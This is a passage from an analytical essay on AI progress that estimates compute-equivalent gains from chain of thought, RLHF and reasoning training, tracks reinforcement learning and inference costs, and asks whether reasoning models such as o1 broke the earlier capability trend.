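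| Technique | Kind | CEG | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model that uses a calculator, search engine and other tools | Tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Prompts | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Scaffolding | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
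| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Solution choice | Over 26 on grade-school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | Data | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT | Data | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues used scores from other papers and ran no experiments themselves. Few of those papers covered enough model sizes to fit a good curve, so they usually calculated only a lower bound. To do this, they found a small model that used the technique and beat a larger model without it, then divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. On GSM8K, for example, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored higher when it wrote out its steps than PaLM with 540 billion parameters did without them. Google trained both on the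 same number of tokens, so the compute ratio equals the size ratio, about 9.

Several things pushed these lower bounds upwards, so they are less cautious than the term suggests. When more than one pair of models qualified, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the pair with the highest gain. The inventors of a technique also tend to publish results on tests where it does well. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little data for its size, which made it a weak baseline.

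Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate for chain of thought, using models from Anthropic that were probably better trained. On seven tests, most of them not mathematical, the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by only 1.2 to 2. On an eighth test, chain of thought improved the score, but the estimate was 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute. This happened because the larger comparison model did worse than the smaller one by chance, so the fitted curve showed performance falling as models got larger.

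The estimates for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific papers, erred in the other direction. A straight-line fit on the MATH benchmark put the gain at a factor of 1,700 from the extra training alone and 1,200,000 with voting among several answers added. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausible. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which shows only that the extra training was worth more than a factor of 67.

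The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT is also doubtful. The paper multiplies a gain of 30 from fine-tuning on demonstrations by 130 from RLHF, but a footnote to the same estimate has 4 in place of 30, which gives 520. The amount of compute used for the extra training is uncertain too. Davidson and colleagues estimated it at 0.31% of pretraining, while the figures OpenAI published come to about 1.8%. The lower estimate leaves out the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into the reinforcement learning.

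But the number is so large mainly because raters barely preferred bigger plain GPT-3 models to smaller ones, so matching even a small improvement through pretraining would take an enormous amount of compute. A CEG in the thousands is therefore better evidence that pretraining was a poor way to get that improvement than that the technique transformed the model. On three tests where InstructGPT did improve on GPT-3, one of truthfulness and two of summarising, its 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a CEG of at least 130.

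*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, rejects this kind of conversion. It lists RLHF, RLVR and tools among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". The objection is sound for tasks that a bare model can't do at any size, such as looking up today's news, because the curve never reaches the improved score. Davidson and colleagues left several agents out of their estimates for this reason. The objection is weaker for exam questions, which larger base models answer better, as long as the improved score is within the curve's range.

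### About tenfold for the first reasoning models

In August 2025, Epoch AI used exam questions to estimate the gain from reasoning training. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then calculated how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate for o1-high (o1 at its highest reasoning effort) was about nine times as much.

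OpenAI reported scores on this test of 50.6% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o1, a rise of 1.2 in log-odds. The increase in pretraining compute that would produce the same rise depends on the slope, meaning how much log-odds rise with each tenfold increase in compute. A slope of about 1.26 would make the rise equivalent to nine times as much compute. With a slope of 1 it would be 16 times as much, and with a slope of 1.5 about 6 times.

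Epoch AI repeated the calculation with two mathematics tests and with other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Reasoning training added little to the total training compute, so on these tests it took much less compute than getting the same gains from pretraining. But on about a tenth of benchmarks, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, so the CEG was about 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with its longest thinking was also four times as large on a mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond.

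The estimate has four main weaknesses, all of which Epoch AI acknowledges. First, nobody outside the companies knows which pairs of models differ only in reasoning training. o1's base model is uncertain, and o3 may have come from the newer GPT-4.1. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the upgrade may have included more than reasoning training. A better base model would inflate the CEG.

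The central figure of 10 also depends on only two companies' models and three tests. Epoch AI could not fit good curves for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok models and had no compute estimates for Gemini, and Llama had no clear reasoning model. Some of the test questions may also have leaked into training data.

A third problem probably makes the estimate too low. Newer GPT models had more compute and better pretraining methods, but the fitted curve attributes the whole improvement to compute. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute alone raises the log-odds by 0.5, and better methods add another 0.5 over the time compute grows tenfold. The fitted slope is then 1, so a rise from 50% to 73% looks equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, although a developer using the old methods would have needed a hundredfold increase.

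Finally, a reasoning model uses more computation per question, which the CEG doesn't include. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to reasoning training and longer thinking, whereas *How well does RL scale* attributes most of it to longer thinking.

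A model with ten times the pretraining compute would also have cost more to run, though less than ten times as much. If developers split the extra compute evenly between parameters and data, the model would be √10, or about 3.2, times larger, and each token would cost about 3.2 times as much. Extended thinking at 10 to 20 times the length is therefore a cheaper way to obtain a given score once, but it can cost more over millions of uses, so a company serving many hard questions might have done better with the larger base model.

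### Why the gain depends on scale

A single factor, such as 10 times the pretraining compute, can describe a technique's gain only if the factor is the same for models of every size. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the factor is constant if the technique shifts the whole line relating capability to the logarithm of compute without changing its slope. If the technique makes the line steeper, the factor grows with compute.

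The clearest evidence for changing slopes comes from pretraining. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the design that modern language models use, with the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. They defined the gain as a function of compute, f(C): the new design trained with C / f(C) matches the old one trained with C. Suppose the old design's loss, above the floor that no compute can remove, falls in proportion to C^(−α) and the new design's in proportion to C^(−β). Setting the two losses equal gives

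f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, f is constant. If α is 80% of β, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the new design's advantage by about 1.6, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by 16.

In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 77 times at 2017 training budgets. Their extrapolation to 2023 budgets gives 352 times, even for an early Transformer recipe. Epoch AI had written that reasoning training was plausibly a larger advance than the Transformer, at least on the benchmarks it studied. Whether that is right depends on the scale at which one measures the Transformer's gain, and on whether gains in loss can be compared with gains in exam scores.

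Gundlach and colleagues also found that gains from separate changes don't multiply. Multiplying the individual effects of one set of changes predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but together the changes produced only a 7.9-fold gain. Post-training gains may not multiply either, as Davidson and colleagues suspected, so multiplying the CEGs of instruction tuning, reasoning and a good harness could overstate their total.

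Whether there appears to be any progress can depend on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at any scale. If developers keep training them with more compute each year and invent nothing else, they remain about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Their advantage over an LSTM still grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale.

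*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the case against a constant multiplier conclusive, and describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. "Conclusive" seems too strong, because the largest Transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figures for recent compute budgets are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted statistical models to published results, found that changes in the exponents had contributed very little. But published results may not show the effect well, since hardly any studies cover how LSTMs scale.

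Tests of chain of thought on PaLM suggest that gains from post-training depend on model size. The prompt that gave the 62-billion-parameter model a CEG of about 9 slightly lowered the smallest model's GSM8K score, which means a CEG below 1. Someone who had tested it only on small models would have discarded a very useful prompt. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a similar case in pretraining. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, brought little benefit when researchers tested it on small models in 2019 but later became important in large ones.

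### Estimates from 2026

Davidson and colleagues measured each technique once, at one scale. Eli and Joel's follow-up for SaferAI tried to estimate a trend over time from such results, but concluded that the data were insufficient without new experiments. In 2026, there was still too little public information on post-training compute to work out a growth rate, according to an Epoch AI newsletter. Its author's personal guess is that improvements in all training software, including post-training, cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He says this guess could easily change.

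Controlled experiments have started on a small scale. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess because they could afford to repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. Over the range they studied, the share of puzzles a model solved at the first attempt followed

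R = R₀(L) + B × log₁₀(C_RL / C₀)

where L is the loss at the end of pretraining, R₀(L) is the score at a fixed reference amount C₀ of reinforcement learning compute, and C_RL is the amount actually used. B is the improvement from each tenfold increase in that compute.

Both parts of the formula depended on pretraining. A lower loss predicted a higher R₀ almost perfectly, and B rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84). More pretraining therefore gave a model a better score after the same reinforcement learning and made further reinforcement learning more productive. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in mathematics across 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

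They also estimated how best to divide a fixed compute budget. Their fitted formula gives reinforcement learning about 20% of the total for a chess model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. DeepSeek used at most about 2.4% as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for pretraining its base model. Results from such small chess models may not apply well to a model with 671 billion parameters. But if they hold even roughly, the first reasoning models got far less reinforcement learning than would have been worthwhile, and a CEG of 10 measures the gain from an early use of the method with too little compute.

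The chess and mathematics results fit the late-use reading, which predicts larger gains from the same technique after more pretraining. They don't rule out the alternative, because a model with more pretraining might also learn new things faster. The formula describes only the early part of reinforcement learning, before scores level off, and it broke down on easy puzzles that the stronger models had nearly mastered.

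## What other inputs grew while pretraining compute stayed flat?

In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, most of the best language models used less than about three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Growth at fivefold a year would have multiplied training compute by about 56. But developers were also paying for more reinforcement learning, longer answers, new training problems and many experiments, so the compute-equivalent gain of about 10 from reasoning training was more expensive than it looks from training compute alone.

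### Reinforcement learning started from almost nothing

When OpenAI (2025) launched o3 in April 2025, four months after o1, it reported an additional "order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". The training figure almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* bases this on an OpenAI chart in which an early version of o1 scored about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little total training, including pretraining, would be unlikely to do that well.

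xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The company said it had used ten times as much compute for this stage as for Grok 3, as reported by Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a chart from the launch that suggests reinforcement learning had drawn level with pretraining. xAI also claims to have made its training six times more efficient, so raw compute may understate the increase.

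Developers that release their weights give firmer numbers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for all post-training, or 0.2% of the pretraining figure. For R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, Lambert counts 147,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or about 5% of pretraining. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost $1 million, about 20% of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek later published a figure of $294,000, less than a third of that estimate. Outside estimates for closed models deserve at least as much doubt, since R1 is the best-documented reasoning model.

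Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that by February 2026 the company, which makes a programming tool, had scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on an unchanged base model and used more compute for post-training than had gone into pretraining. The table compares these models with two for which Epoch AI made estimates from published details.

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Compared with pretraining |
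|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | About 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | About 10²³ FLOP | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 chip-hours | About 5% |
| Grok 4 | Undisclosed | About 100%, judging by xAI's chart |
| Composer 1.5 | Undisclosed | Over 100%, for all post-training |

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds little to total training compute when reinforcement learning starts as a small share. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the total rises by 9%, from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining amount. If it starts at 10%, the total rises from 1.1 to 2 times that amount, and if it starts equal to pretraining, the total rises from 2 to 11 times, a 5.5-fold increase. The early gains required little extra training compute, but a company could scale up from such a small share only once.

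### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not published training compute for GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less. It argues that OpenAI got more from spending on post-training than from spending on pretraining. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

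Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a hypothetical in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If the new methods improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, then $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would give equal performance for about a ninth of the total cost. This calculation converts the compute-equivalent gain into a saving, so it has all the uncertainty of that estimate.

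The saving doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself to get an even better model. Epoch AI argues that post-training a large model takes more time and experimental compute, because the model has to attempt every practice problem, and that good practice problems were scarce. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially in programming. This account is plausible, but Epoch AI inferred it from outside the company.

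According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and Epoch AI thinks o3 may have had a newer base.

### How the forecast has held up in 2026

In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the rapid growth of post-training compute to last little more than another year. By then, tripling post-training compute would mean nearly tripling the whole training budget, so its growth would have to slow to the growth rate of total training compute. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

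Cursor's models fit the forecast well. Cursor spent more on post-training than on pretraining for Composer 1.5. It says in *Composer 2.5* that it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. One would expect this from a developer that could no longer increase reinforcement learning cheaply. But Cursor normally starts from other developers' base models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so its spending may not resemble OpenAI's.

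*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on Xiaomi's open-weight models, puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for the Pro version and $0.9 million for Flash. The Pro figure is about nine times what DeepSeek spent on R1 some twenty months earlier. At the pace between o1 and o3, tenfold every four months, the cost would have risen 100,000-fold. The two companies may count costs differently, but evidently not every developer kept up that pace. Xiaomi was still getting returns. As it spent more, the Pro model's score on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, rose steadily from 58.4 to 72.6.

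The same report divides the Pro model's training costs into 43.8% for writing attempts, 43.5% for updating the weights and 12.7% for grading. Running models to write and grade attempts therefore accounted for 56.5% of the spending.

The forecast for GPT-6 remains unchecked because there is no public compute figure for GPT-6 Astra. Even that figure might not explain why growth slowed. Epoch AI acknowledged that a shortage of good data or practice problems might limit training before compute did.

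### Training or longer answers?

With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 20 to 60 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its better scores came partly from longer answers. To separate this from the effect of training, Epoch AI calculated the newer model's compute-equivalent gain over the older one twice, first with extended thinking off and then with it on. It credited the first gain to training, then divided the second gain by the first and credited the result to longer thinking. The two contributions were roughly equal. Because the factors multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain would be about 3.2-fold from each.

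Ord objects that the comparison should hold output length constant. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so some of the gain Epoch AI credited to training came from longer outputs. When he plotted the newer model's scores on an AIME-style test against the number of tokens it wrote, the trend rose from about 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in tokens, or 30 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, writing two to three times as much adds 9 to 14 points even if the model reasons no better. A thirtyfold increase, roughly what Ord found in one comparison, adds about 44. The older model's score was only slightly below the trend line, so training added little at equal length.

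The arithmetic is sound if Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the base model, but the conclusion that longer thinking provided most of the gain depends on the order in which the two factors are counted. Ord adds training first and length second. Someone who started by giving the old model more tokens would find that they helped little, as DeepSeek found when it took a vote among 16 of GPT-4o's answers, and would then credit nearly everything to training. Neither training nor longer reasoning achieves much alone, and Ord himself says that reinforcement learning "unlocked" the productive use of longer reasoning.

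Training choices can also change how much a model gains from thinking longer. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with a fixed cap on answer length improved accuracy within the cap but reduced the gain from thinking longer. Only its main comparison repeated the training with three random seeds, and the researchers don't claim that the effect is universal. Still, if the length cap affects the slope of Ord's line, the slope depends partly on training.

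Ord finds a similar imbalance between inference scaling and reinforcement learning scaling in OpenAI's charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ten times the reinforcement learning compute therefore improved the score only about as much as three times the inference compute.

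Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that this evidence is thin because the slopes come from a few points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers. Ord cites a later version with labeled axes, which partly answers the objection. But Epoch AI also notes that in a study at much smaller scales, an improved training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. The exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference may therefore have changed since o1.

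### Do long answers remain expensive?

For a company, the two inputs differ mainly in when it pays for them. Suppose it spends as much on running a model as it spent on training it. Reasoning training might add 1% to the training bill but make every answer 30 times as long, which would raise total spending from 2 to about 31 times the original training bill. The real increase would be smaller because not every request needs a long answer, but Ord is right that counting only training compute leaves out a large cost.

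Epoch AI replies that this cost falls quickly for any given level of ability. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost generally falls five- to tenfold a year.

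Part of the saving comes from training cheaper models on an expensive model's answers, as DeepSeek did with its reasoning models. Tom Cunningham, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, adds that many requests recur, so a solution found once can serve later users, which makes the original reasoning closer to an investment than a running cost. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) draws a related distinction between inference for outside users and inference within a company's own training programme. However, a model trained on another model's answers may be brittle outside the benchmarks developers use to measure it, and customers who want the newest abilities still pay full price.

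Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes that the newest abilities have become more expensive relative to the work they replace. It used data from METR, an evaluator that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Across successive frontier models, running the model did not become more expensive as a fraction of the cost of a human doing the task. Task length kept doubling about every three months even when Redwood limited spending to 1/32 of the human cost.

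Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that larger tasks naturally take more tokens. An agent that writes ten times as much to do a job ten times as long has not become less efficient. This weakens the case that recent progress on long tasks depends on using more and more inference compute relative to task size. It doesn't refute Ord's result for the first reasoning models, because their answers grew thirtyfold on exam questions that stayed the same size.

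### Experiments, human work and borrowed reasoning

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only 9.6% of it on the final runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of actual computation may be higher.

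Reasoning training needs experiments of its own. Lambert reports that a single test run in research on scaling reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. By comparison, the whole reinforcement learning stage of the open model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B took about 134,000 GPU-hours (200 GPUs for four weeks).

OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, reasoning methods saved $180 million on one final run, which is small compared with a $4 billion increase in yearly R&D spending. The increase also paid for work unrelated to reasoning, so only part of it should be attributed to GPT-5. Even so, the cost of the final run excludes most of what OpenAI spent learning how to achieve the gain.

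Human labor is another input. xAI describes a "massive data collection effort" to extend its checkable problems from mathematics and programming to many other fields, but doesn't give the cost. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplied some of the contractors for InstructGPT, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI suspects that the time it takes to build checkable problems is one reason post-training compute didn't grow faster.

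Later developers can teach a model to reason with much less compute by training it on the outputs of an existing reasoning model. Before using reinforcement learning, Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron on data from DeepSeek-R1. The tiny shares for these two models in the table therefore exclude the reinforcement learning used to train o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

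Training on reasoning models' output also makes it harder to separate pretraining from post-training. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* takes the non-reasoning version of Grok 3's strong performance on the 2025 AIME as a sign that xAI trained it on such output. DeepSeek-V3's 5,000 chip-hours of post-training leave out the work of building the earlier reasoning model, based on DeepSeek-V2.5, whose output it learned from. If a developer puts such text into pretraining, pretraining compute can stay flat while the data reflects more and more reinforcement learning. Adding the reasoning model's compute to that of the model trained on its output would correct this, but the same reasoning model may have supplied data for many others, and there is no agreed way to divide its compute among them.

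### Did total inputs rise smoothly?

Total resources rose throughout, but the compute used for individual models did not rise steadily. Growth in the training compute of the best models slowed after GPT-4, and GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning compute rose tenfold between o1 and o3, but it started so low that total training compute hardly changed. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew by about 80% in a year, and the industry's supply of chips multiplied. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips.

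The arrival of reasoning models therefore looks like a sudden change in how companies used a growing budget. That makes the gain less mysterious than it seems from pretraining compute alone, but it doesn't show that ability rose in proportion to total inputs. OpenAI's R&D figures cover only two years, and the later figure is a projection.

The public record has the largest gaps for the most important models. OpenAI has not published the reinforcement learning compute for o1, o3 or GPT-5, and xAI has given only relative figures for Grok 4. There is also no public account of how either company divides its R&D compute between pretraining and reasoning experiments, what it pays for human-made problems, or how much of its pretraining text came from earlier reasoning models. Without those figures, outsiders can tell that reasoning models cost more than their final training runs, but not whether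 they cost two times as much or twenty.

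## Do these gains count as discontinuities?

Ability can jump even while total spending rises smoothly, so the budgets behind reasoning models don't settle whether progress broke its earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures how many years early an advance arrived. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the size of a jump is

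size = (new record − last record) / r − t

where r is the earlier rate of progress per year and t is the number of years since the last record. Suppose a record stood at 600 units, had been growing by 2 units a year, and reached 800 five years later. The extra 200 units would normally have taken 100 years, so the advance came 95 years early.

AI Impacts calls a jump a moderate discontinuity if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress on the previous trend, and a large one if it equals at least 100 years. It also calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from any plausible continuation. It examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, from 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of these as adding more to some metric than another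 century on the previous trend would have.

These counts overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain them. Even so, each trend averaged only about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years. AI Impacts says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it has found no convincing argument for expecting a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, though it considers the question open.

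Two famous advances in AI did not reach even the moderate threshold. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular in 2012, was not a jump of that size in image recognition either, although it could be compared with only two earlier years of results.

### How early did o1 arrive?

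The Epoch Capabilities Index has a long enough trend for language models to try this method. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index combines nearly 40 benchmarks. A single benchmark is too short-lived to show a long trend, because models tend to reach the top of one within one to three years. On the index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

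In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126.2 points, so the record rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3.0 points a year. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 135.8, and the smaller o1-mini, which scored 136.6. The full o1 followed in December with 142.7.

At the earlier rate, o1's 12.7-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have taken 4.2 years. It took half a year, so o1 arrived about 3.7 years early. The table repeats the calculation with two faster estimates of the earlier rate, both from Epoch AI's fitted lines.

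| Earlier rate | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 points a year (GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 1.7 years early | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 6 points a year (record-setting models without reasoning training, 2023 to early 2025) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 8.3 points a year (all record-setting models, late 2021 to April 2024) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Every figure is well below ten years. Even at the slowest earlier rate, o1 would have needed about 161.5 points to count as a moderate discontinuity, and no model scored that high until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The table also makes o1's jump look larger by treating the September and December releases as one. Measured from o1-mini, which held the record by then, o1 came only 1.7 years early.

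The slowest rate is the least reliable of the three because it depends on only two models. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. At the top of that range, GPT-4 would be as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there would be no progress to extrapolate and the formula would give o1 a jump of unlimited size. AI Impacts would be unlikely to call a discontinuity robust on this basis. The longer trends are more reliable, and by their measure o1 arrived one to two years early.

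A ten-year threshold is also very hard to meet in a field that moves this fast. At 8.3 points a year, ten years of progress is 83 points, nearly twice the gap between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and the record in June 2026. A model that arrives eighteen months early can still upset the plans of competitors and regulators, but it isn't a discontinuity of the kind AI Impacts found in the history of explosives, where nuclear weapons arrived about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight.

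### A small step and a steeper slope

A technology's rate of progress can also change without a large jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until a new class of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it.

The slope of progress in language models also seems to have changed. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rises by 8.3 points a year up to April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025, which is about 90% faster. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 1.3 to 3.1. A bent line fitted the 17 record-setting models better than a straight one, but Epoch AI did not compare it with a smoothly accelerating curve.

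The timing fits poorly with the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration. The best estimate for when it began is 8 April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview, and the 90% interval ends in August, still before the release.

However, two features of the analysis may have made the bend appear earlier than it was. First, Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, so the fit could not include a sudden step. If scores jump in September, the steeper line must then start before September to pass through the later points. Second, the table behind the analysis gives Gemini 1.5 Pro 132.3 points and a date of May 2024, but a newer table gives the May version only 127.2 and assigns the high score to a version from late September. The older data therefore contained a jump of about four points in May that probably happened in the autumn.

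Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a method that allows for a step. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, used them to predict the following months, and repeated this with more and more of the data. It applied this method to the general index, METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete, and two indexes that Epoch AI built, one from mathematics tests and one from a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML.

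On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then progressed two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break. The blog post on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, also warns that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single breakpoint suggests.

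WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not been training their models for those conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

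The September 2026 table gives a rough split between the step and the slope. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the fitted line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. This 4.7-point step equals about nine months of progress at the other models' rate. After that, the reasoning line rose by 14 points a year and the other line by 6, so the steeper slope had added as much as the step after seven months. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above the extrapolated line for other models, and more than 13 of those points came from the slope.

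### How much of the acceleration came from reasoning training?

The two-line comparison exaggerates how cleanly the models divide. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also reflects better base models, longer answers and everything else developers improved in 2025 and 2026.

A better estimate comes from comparing reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developer. The table uses Epoch AI's scores.

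| Ordinary model | Score | Reasoning model | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | o1 | 142.7 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 136.2 | 1.0 |

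The comparison between DeepSeek's two models is the most informative because they share the same base model. o1's unusually large lead over GPT-4o could be partly due to a newer base model. A typical gain is six or seven points, or about a year of progress at the earlier rate.

A gain of this size is enough to explain the initial step, but it accounts for only about a third of the 18-point lead the reasoning line had by June 2026. Because a developer can turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model only once, something had to keep improving afterwards for the slope to stay steep. The most obvious candidate is reinforcement learning, which developers scaled up quickly from a very small share of training.

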